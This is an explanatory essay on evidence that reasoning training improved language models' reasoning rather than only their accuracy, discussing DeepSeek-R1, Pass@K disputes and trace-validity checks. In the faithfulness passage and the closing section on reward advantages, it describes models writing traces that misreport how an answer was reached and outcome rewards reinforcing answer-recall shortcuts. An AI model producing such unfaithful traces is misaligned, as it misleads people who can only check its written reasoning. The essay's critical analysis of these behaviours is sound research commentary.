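# Evidence that training improved a language model's reasoning and not only its accuracy

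## What it means to say that training improved reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On problems in mathematics, programming or logic, many models write out their working before answering. The text between the question and the final answer is called the trace, or chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem, gets √169 = 13, adds 5 + 12 + 13 and answers 30 cm.

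Papers on training methods often report that a method improved a model's reasoning. The evidence is usually higher accuracy, the share of final answers that match an answer key. Accuracy is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

### How models learn to write traces

Training for reasoning begins with a model that can already continue ordinary text. The starting model is the model just before this training, and it often has considerable ability.

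*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines supervised fine-tuning as training a model on example texts to predict each token from the tokens before it. When the examples are worked solutions, the model learns both their content and their style, because the procedure doesn't distinguish necessary steps from phrasing. Distillation is usually the same procedure with examples from a stronger model.

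In outcome-reward training, the model writes its own attempts, and a program rewards the ones that end in the right answer. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took an existing training method and replaced the network that scored outputs with a function that checks the result.

The best-known demonstration comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training an experimental model, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The algorithm made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME,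 an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also distilled its later model, R1, into several smaller ones.

DeepSeek wrote that the model "successfully learns improved reasoning strategies". That may well be right, but the rise in accuracy doesn't establish it, partly because the phrase has several meanings.

### Five claims in one phrase

"Reasons better" can mean at least five things, and any one can be true while the others are false. The triangle is enough to distinguish them.

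Saying that training improved reasoning can mean that the model's steps are more often valid. A valid trace contains every step the answer needs, and each step follows from the problem or from earlier steps. Barez and colleagues describe invalid traces that still reach the right answer. For example, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the perimeter right, without ever mentioning the correction.

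Improved reasoning can mean that the trace is easier to check, so that an outside reader can recover the answer from the trace alone, a property researchers call sufficiency. R1-Zero produced traces that mixed English and Chinese, which made even correct derivations harder to verify. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the traces became easier to read and check, but performance dropped slightly.

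Faithfulness is a separate question of whether the trace states what actually led the model to its answer. If the prompt contains the line "the perimeter is 30 cm", a model could copy the 30 and write a flawless Pythagorean derivation around it. Every step would be valid, but the trace would misreport where the answer came from. Papers define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be logically sound as well as causally relevant and complete, while Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use "faithfulness" for internal consistency as graded by another language model. A paper can report higher faithfulness in the latter sense without having examined what caused any answer.

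Causal dependence is how much the final answer changes when someone cuts, edits or replaces the trace. If someone changes the 13 to a 14 halfway through and the model still answers 30, the answer did not depend on the written hypotenuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers cut traces off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how often that early answer matched the final one. Early agreement was correlated with flawed traces, even among correct answers. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning just before it, as one would expect if the model had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning.

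The last meaning is that the model can apply the skill to new problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a clear case where this did not happen. A model fine-tuned only on solutions that work forward from the givens solved nearly all of the problems that suit this approach, but only 60–65% of those that call for working backward.

Measurements confirm that these properties do not always improve together. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that gains in accuracy from outcome-reward training correlated with gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement) but not significantly with gains in causal dependence (0.17). A researcher who measured only sufficiency would therefore have drawn a more favorable conclusion than one who measured only causal dependence.

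### Other ways to get a higher score

Each of the five claims competes with duller explanations of the same accuracy gain.

The simplest change that training can make is one of style, meaning wording, length, layout and tone. This can raise the score by itself, because an automatic grader may reject a right answer in the wrong format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the effect of a short training run to formatting. About 86% of the measured change inside the model was complete within the first 50 steps. When training continued for 2,000 steps beyond the apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30% to about 41%. The paper counts this as a genuine gain in reasoning, but a modest one compared with the formatting effect.

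A model may also recall the answer if the test problems or close copies of them were in its training data, and produce plausible working to go with it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists such contamination among the factors that confuse the debate over what this training does.

A model can get better at guessing without memorizing particular problems, by learning what answers tend to look like. In one synthetic test where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, a random guess is right about 4% of the time. A model that always answers 0 scores about 15%, because any product with a zero factor is zero.

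Training may only have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had. The usual evidence for this comes from repeated sampling. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, with enough attempts at each problem, the starting model solves as many problems as the trained model, and then more. They concluded that training makes the model favor solution paths it could already produce and adds no new ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that the starting model may reach many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, so counting correct answers overstates how well the model reasons.

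Unlike the others, this last explanation allows that the traces are valid more often after training. The starting model might produce a valid derivation one time in five and the trained model four times in five, without the trained model having learned anything new. Training can also make a model use an existing ability more often and teach it something new at the same time. In *Select and Improve*, a model fine-tuned on a mixture of forward and backward solutions began at about 80% accuracy, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95% or more on both kinds of problem. Part of the gain came from choosing the strategy that fitted the problem, and part from getting better at working backward.

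### Why accuracy cannot decide

A short identity shows the gap between accuracy and valid reasoning. Let p be the share of traces that are valid, a the chance of a right answer after a valid trace, and b the chance of a right answer after an invalid one. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

This equation holds for any model and any test, because every trace is either valid or not. Wen and colleagues use it in a proof that, if a is larger than b, rewarding right answers tends to raise p. A benchmark measures the left-hand side, which leaves three unknowns on the right.

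Suppose a hypothetical model starts with p = 0.40, a = 0.95 and b = 0.25. Its accuracy is 0.38 + 0.15, or 53%. After training, its accuracy is 67%. This could be because p rose to 0.60 and nothing else changed, or because b rose to about 0.48 while p stayed the same.

| | p | a | b | Accuracy | Right answers that rest on a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 53% | 72% |
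| Trained, more traces valid | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 67% | 85% |
| Trained, more right answers after invalid traces | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 67% | 57% |

The last column is p·a divided by accuracy, which is the share of right answers that have valid traces. The two trained models have the same score, but this share rose in one and fell in the other. Even if p had fallen to 0.30, accuracy would still have risen to 67% with b at 0.55.

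A high b means that the written steps don't account for the answer. The model may have guessed or recalled the answer, but it may also have reached it through sound computation that it didn't write down.

Measuring p, a and b requires some way of checking traces, and for ordinary prose there is no mechanical one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got around this with synthetic grade-school problems. The problem generator stores every quantity and what it depends on, so a program can check a trace line by line. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and then tested it on longer problems. At 23 operations, the hardest level, the 4,096 test problems divided like this:

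| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

This gives p ≈ 0.42, a ≈ 0.94, b ≈ 0.32 and an accuracy of 58%. About 68% of the correct answers have valid traces. These figures are close to those of the invented starting model, which is some evidence that the invented numbers are realistic.

The 750 right answers after invalid traces have fairly ordinary causes. In 234 of the traces, a step used the wrong quantity but still produced the right value, and in 119, a wrong value was later multiplied by zero. Another 352 were too malformed for the checker to parse. The checker can also pass a trace that gives a wrong answer, because it ignores which operation combines two quantities.

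The same counts show how the identity helps explain a change in accuracy. At 20 operations the model's accuracy was 83%, with p ≈ 0.80 and b ≈ 0.32. Between 20 and 23 operations, p nearly halved while b barely changed, so the change in accuracy reflected a change in the share of valid traces. Establishing this required the checker. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a small model and artificial problems to the strongest systems.

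There is some evidence that b is above zero in much larger models too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports right answers with wrong reasoning in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. The researchers chose the 32 questions because a weaker model had reached right answers on them only through bad reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems.

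Two models with equal accuracy can also differ in the quality of their reasoning. Pathak and colleagues found two models that both scored 63.6% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. A language model used as a grader rated one model's reasoning 16.5 points higher out of 100 than the other's, based on the traces in which each model was most confident. How strongly this gap supports a difference in reasoning depends on whether the ratings reflect the arguments or the style in which they were written.

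*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides an extreme case of accuracy rising without an obvious improvement in written reasoning. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, a model predicted which of two research ideas would do better with about 38% accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 71%, and in one version of that training the reasoning traces got shorter over time. In a separate run without the fine-tuning, the model stopped writing any reasoning partway through but still received the reward for correct format.

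### Who needs the difference

Someone who can check a model's answers doesn't need to care how the model reached them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that scientists use AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, without knowing how it makes its predictions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further and thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. This attitude is reasonable for a computer program that runs or a proof that a machine can check.

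Judging a model by accuracy alone is not reasonable when the reader can check only the trace. A doctor reading a model's diagnosis, or a lawyer reading its analysis of a case, has no answer key. Suppose a careful reader uses the two trained models with 67% accuracy and accepts an answer only after confirming that its trace is valid. With the first model she accepts 60 answers in 100, of which 57 are right. With the second she accepts 40, of which 38 are right. For her, training did not improve the second model, because she can't tell its other 29 right answers from the 31 wrong ones that also follow invalid traces.

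*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw answers they could not verify themselves. Adding the model's reasoning trace, or a summary of it, raised their trust in the answer whether it was right or wrong. If training makes traces more convincing without making them more valid, it makes people more likely to trust wrong answers.

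### Whether traces are reasoning at all

Researchers disagree about what a trace is. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Kambhampati and colleagues reject reading traces as thought. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that reasoning in these models is not meaningfully separate from inference, and that the debate should shift to measurable properties.

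Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three views of where a model's reasoning happens, each of which leads to different predictions. If the written words carry the reasoning, changing a key step should change the answer, and meaningless text of the same length should not help. If writing helps only by giving the model more computation, filler text should do nearly as well as meaningful sentences. If the reasoning happens mainly in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes each token, then the answer will often be settled there before it appears in the written reasoning. Wang treats the hidden-state view as the best default, with exceptions for tasks that require the model to write out its working, and acknowledges that few existing experiments hold the amount of computation fixed while varying the other factors.

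*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a middle position that seems more useful for reading the evidence. It describes a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They need the board because nothing else survives a reset, but it leaves out whatever they worked out mentally in each interval, and the notes may be in a private shorthand that an observer misreads. On this view, an answer can depend heavily on the trace even if the trace explains it poorly, so testing whether the answer causally depends on the trace does not establish whether the trace is faithful.

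Researchers can check whether steps are valid or whether a skill transfers without settling this dispute. Limited access to reasoning traces is a more practical obstacle. OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. Outsiders get summaries, which may show valid reasoning even when the trace itself is invalid.

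## Showcased examples and counts of reflective phrases

Papers that include reasoning traces usually show only one or two, chosen because they are striking. Many also include a graph in which words such as "wait" become more common during training. These examples and word counts are the most common and the weakest evidence that a method improved reasoning.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. Partway through training, R1-Zero was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. It squared twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers as well.

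The excerpt doesn't show the model correcting anything. The algebra before the interruption is right, and the steps after it square the same equation in the same way. Going back could have been useful, because squaring produces an equation with four real roots, only one of which solves the original. But the excerpt ends before the model tests a root or gives an answer, so a reader can't tell whether the interruption helped.

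DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts. The list included "wait", "mistake" and "verify", as well as common words like "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as "a distinct change in reasoning patterns".

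Others repeated the claim more strongly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later revised to cover DeepSeek's work, describes a model that "spontaneously learns to pause and re-evaluate its reasoning". One truncated trace and a word count are weak evidence for this stronger claim.

### What a search will find anyway

DeepSeek presented its trace as "interesting", not as a random sample. Suppose that 1% of a starting model's traces contain a dramatic reconsideration. Someone who searches 500 independent traces then has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one, and will find five on average. An author could therefore print a striking example without having trained the model.

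R1-Zero's training produced many more responses to search, about 5.3 million (512 at each of 10,400 steps). If the responses were independent, a behavior that occurs once in a million responses would have about a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once. They aren't fully independent, since attempts at the same problem resemble each other, but with this many responses such a rare behavior would still be likely to appear.

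Searching for an example also removes almost all of its value as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis is that the trained model still reconsiders in 1% of its traces, as it did before training, and another is that it now does so in 20%. A search of 500 traces would find an example 99.3% of the time under the first hypothesis and almost always under the second, so finding one favors the second by a factor of only 1.007. If a single trace drawn at random shows the behavior, that favors the second hypothesis by a factor of 20, even if the trace is word for word the same as the one found by searching.

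### The same phrases before training

Checking the starting model can show whether it used reflective phrases before training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's own prompt to run DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems from MATH. The starting model already wrote "Aha! I can use this" in a trigonometry solution and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in one about Pascal's triangle.

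Liu and colleagues also picked their examples, but one example was enough to show that the behavior existed before reinforcement learning, which was all they needed to show. Measuring how often it occurred is harder. They found that "wait" and "try again" often appeared without reflection, so they left both out of their keyword list. The more specific phrases they kept could also appear without reflection. One solution contained "check again" only because the model was trying values of k in turn. They therefore cross-checked the keywords against the judgments of another model, GPT-4o-mini.

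Vocabulary also differs between model families. Llama models often wrote "think again", while DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate", so a fixed word list can make one family look more reflective than another. Liu and colleagues also counted a question as showing reflection if any of eight responses did. Under that rule, a behavior found in 1% of responses shows up in nearly 8% of questions. Liu and colleagues establish that the starting model reflects, and they agree that R1-Zero does so more often.

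Some of that increase may only reflect longer responses. R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, about eight times the starting model's 621. DeepSeek describes no correction for length in its word counts. If the responses it counted grew by the same factor, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words would mean that they had become slightly rarer relative to the rest of the text. Longer responses may also explain the timing of the spike in "wait". DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and reports that responses jumped in length as a result, but it doesn't connect this to the spike.

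Responses can get longer for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the length of the response, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. When they removed this bias in training a small model, its wrong answers became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy.

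They also tested whether responses with reflection were more accurate. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, which pooling responses across questions would not do.

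### When changing course helps

A model can write a phrase such as "wait" without changing its argument. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, therefore looked for actual changes of approach. They counted a trace only if it contained such a phrase and a judge model, GPT-4o, found that the model had then dropped or corrected its earlier plan.

The researchers trained three small models with GRPO and saved copies (checkpoints) every 50 steps. They trained the smallest separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and the other two on mathematics alone. They then sampled every checkpoint repeatedly, collecting more than a million traces.

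| Model and task | Traces with a change of approach | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model rarely changed its approach, and it did not do so more often with training. In mathematics, accuracy was lower when it did. The paper's pooled results show 2.6% accuracy with a change and 16.4% without, but this exaggerates the difference because most of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles that the model almost never solved.

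Some of the gap in mathematics arises because models change course more often on hard problems. Comparing traces on the same problem reduced the smallest model's deficit from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining deficit doesn't show that changing course does harm, since a model may change course because its attempt is already failing.

Crosswords were the exception, as traces with a change of approach were about twice as accurate as those without one. The benefit appeared mainly at low temperature, where the model's word choice is less random, and reversed at the highest temperature tested. The overall advantage was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for which clue was being solved. The changes also weren't entirely spontaneous, because the crossword instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

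Prompting models to reconsider had a clearer effect. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with the largest gains where its first attempt had been most uncertain. The 7B model gained 6 points on a smaller sample, but the Llama model lost 4. These figures compare the second attempt with the first, not with a second attempt under a neutral instruction, so the wording may not account for all of the gains.

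The study is weaker evidence about R1-Zero itself. Training raised the three models' accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 points. Their solutions were limited to 750 tokens, and the judge saw only the first 4,096 characters of a trace. The researchers also tested the finished DeepSeek-R1 and again found lower accuracy after a change of approach, 20% against 54%. But DeepSeek reports 97.3% for R1 on the same benchmark, so these test conditions probably kept it from reasoning as it normally does. Changes of approach are also hard to identify. Human annotators agreed only moderately on a 20-trace sample (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although GPT-4o matched their majority vote well.

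### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models, counting its uses per 1,000 tokens to correct for length. Their clearest case is OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. The word was nearly absent after pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from general text. It became common during mid-training, a later stage on selected data that here included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency.

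The table gives some of their results, with accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark drawn from MATH.

| Training | Accuracy before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
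| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 16.9% → 76.0% | below 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |

Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied outcome-reward training directly to starting models whose outputs lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, though some of the gain probably came from formatting, since at least one starting model did badly because of its prompt. The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. The exception, General-Reasoner, used it mostly for real self-corrections. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that lacked the word adopted it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

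One experiment showed that a model's accuracy can rise while its use of "Wait" falls. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After they applied reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear once in three million tokens. Many responses had been hitting the length limit, which could have favored shorter responses, but the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

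The word "wait" can still be meaningful. In another test, the researchers gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47% of the flawed solutions and 20% of the correct ones. Afterward, it did so after 74% and 25%. The trained model raised more false alarms, but it also distinguished errors from correct steps better. This is evidence that training improved one part of its reasoning, which a word count alone could not have shown.

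Replacing the word count with a judge model is risky. In 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning, human annotators found the share containing a genuine revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second model's labels roughly matched the humans'.

The reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues studied used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and R1-Zero has 671 billion, so their results don't establish how much R1-Zero learned to reconsider. They do show that "wait" can become more frequent because a model picked it up in earlier training, and that accuracy can rise steeply without it.

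### Turning examples into evidence

A chosen example can prove that a behavior exists, and it can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, as DeepSeek's did. To support a claim that training changed how a model reasons, examples need to come from a random sample or from a rule fixed before anyone reads the traces, such as printing the first response to every fiftieth problem. Registering a prediction before testing it also exposes wrong guesses, as when Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait" would lose its connection to errors during training and their own test contradicted it.

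Each trace also needs to be compared with one from the starting model on the same problem and with the same settings. Lowering the temperature alone, from 1.0 to 0.6, raised the trained OLMo-3's use of "wait" from about 12 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, a bigger change than training had produced at either model's original setting. Even a well-matched random sample shows only how often a behavior occurs. Judging whether the reconsiderations are sound requires expert grading, and finding out whether the answer depends on them requires editing individual steps.

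Authors should print failures alongside successes. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the Llama model to reconsider, its accuracy fell because 36,439 right answers became wrong and only 27,106 wrong answers became right. Any of those 27,106 corrections would still have made an impressive example.

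## Checking whether the written steps are valid

A reader can check a trace line by line and mark each step that does not follow from the problem or from earlier steps. If the share of traces that pass this check rises during training, the model's written reasoning has improved. This is stronger evidence than an example trace or a word count, but its strength depends on how many mistakes the checker catches and which traces the researchers compare.

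### Wrong answers and wrong steps

The usual way of separating wrong answers from wrong steps comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind researchers trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one written step is wrong.

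Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first wrong step, meaning one that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They did this for 200 correctly answered problems per version.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error | Trace error if both annotators must agree / if one is enough |
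|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% / 18.0% |
| Outcome-based only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% / 31.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome-based | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6% / 19.6% |

The outcome-based training was an early form of outcome-reward training in which the model wrote 96 attempts at each problem and then learned from those that reached the right answer. Used alone, it gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions but a much higher trace error. When added after imitation, it reduced final-answer error by two points and barely changed trace error.

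The last column shows how uncertain these figures are. Annotators disagreed so often that the ranges for all three versions overlap. One of the paper's examples suggests why they disagreed. A man uses 6 face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. A strict reader would reject the first step, while a lenient one would treat it as a wording mistake.

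### What counts as a mistake

Programs can apply a fixed standard when the problems are artificial enough. The checker that Puduppully and colleagues used on synthetic word problems tests whether the trace defines every quantity before using it, whether each step reads exactly the quantities it should, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the last line computes what the question asked. If a step should add Q and w but the model adds A and w, the checker rejects the step even when A and Q both equal 21 and the sum is right. At the hardest level, 51% of the invalid traces that reached right answers had only faults of this sort, which a reader can find only by comparing the trace with the problem.

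When steps are written in ordinary prose, a grader has to read them, and the grader's instructions determine what counts as valid. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one set of instructions under which the grader stops at the first incorrect or unjustified step. Another set allows full marks only for a complete proof, and rejects a proof that skips a case or applies a theorem without checking its conditions. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), annotators instead awarded up to seven points for covering the steps of a reference solution. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. That rubric could also penalize a valid solution that takes a different approach.

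The choice of standard can change the number of traces judged invalid by a factor of ten. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a sound argument for the answer. A grader told to stop at the first error would reject all 24 traces, while one that counted only errors in steps the answer needs would reject between two and nine, depending on how many of the slips were in those steps.

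Models trained with outcome rewards often write long traces with abandoned attempts. In a comparison before and after training, a strict rubric may therefore count more errors against the trained model, even if its final arguments are better.

### The dispute over Pass@K

The best-known argument over whether training improves reasoning began with a measure that ignores steps altogether. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are right:

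Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n, and the fraction is the chance that all K chosen attempts are wrong. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 64 attempts, its Pass@1 on that problem is 3%, but its Pass@32 is 75%. Raising K therefore shifts the measure from what a model does typically to what it can do occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with versions trained on outcome rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (K = 1), but the starting models overtook them once K reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at K = 128. During one training run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to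 42.5% while Pass@256 fell. Distillation, by contrast, raised one model's results at every K.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training adds no new solution paths, but this may not hold for every training run. Wen and colleagues cite another group that reported statistically significant improvements for K up to 1,024.

Guessing is a more serious problem, because answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind right answers on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same pattern in programming,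 where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Wen and colleagues replied with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the trace are right. The formula is the same, except that c becomes the number of attempts that meet both conditions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on outcome rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the starting model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap on CoT-Pass@K was small on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. They suggest that the easier problems were within the starting model's reach or in its training data, and that Minerva's physics questions were too unlike the mathematics used in training.

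The reading by Yue and colleagues was in effect a small CoT-Pass@K test with human judges, and it showed no advantage for the trained model. Wen and colleagues had far too many traces to read, so they used a judge model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it for several verdicts on each trace and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) cast doubt on that judge in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They took 720 correct solutions by newer models and changed one number in the middle of each, so that the surrounding steps no longer supported it. The judge approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges also approved altered and original solutions at the same rate. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. Some of these edits may be harmless in a long trace where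 the model rechecks its work, but a judge that followed the steps should have rejected more of the altered solutions.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 points for models of the Qwen2.5 generation and only 4.1 for newer ones. The newer models' traces may nearly always be valid, but we can't conclude that from a judge that misses inserted errors. On the older models, judges rejected many traces that led to right answers, so the gap that Wen and colleagues found reflects some real difference between the two models' traces. The traces could differ in validity or in how clearly they lead to their answers.

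Even with a perfect judge, CoT-Pass@K at large K shows only whether a model can produce a valid trace at all. If training raises the share of valid traces on a problem from 1 in 100 to 80 in 100, CoT-Pass@K at K = 1,024 is close to 100% both before and after. Showing that a model's traces are valid more often requires a comparison at K = 1.

### Can rewarding answers teach valid steps?

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better traces. GRPO compares each attempt's reward R, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the rewards of its group. The attempt's advantage is (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

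As before, p is the share of valid traces, and a and b are the chances of a right answer after a valid and an invalid trace. In a large group, μ is simply the accuracy, p·a + (1 − p)·b. Valid traces earn a reward of a on average, and invalid ones earn b, so their average advantages are

valid: (a − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

invalid: (b − μ)/σ = −p(a − b)/σ

If a is larger than b, valid traces have a positive average advantage and invalid ones a negative average advantage. For the invented starting model used earlier (p = 0.40, a = 0.95, b = 0.25), these averages are +0.84 and −0.56. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises p. Their proof assumes a large group that contains both right and wrong answers, and covers only the training problems.

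These are averages, and the invalid traces may include some that training strongly reinforces. Suppose the starting model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are invalid. Of these, 15 use a shortcut that always works, such as recalling the answer, and the other 45 always fail. This gives b = 0.25, as before. The shortcut traces have an advantage of +0.94, higher than the +0.84 for valid traces, because the reward depends only on the answer. Training would therefore make both the shortcut and valid reasoning more common, and failures rarer. Once failures are rare, almost every invalid trace uses the shortcut, and b approaches 1. If a is still 0.95, b then exceeds it, and the same formulas give invalid traces the higher average advantage.

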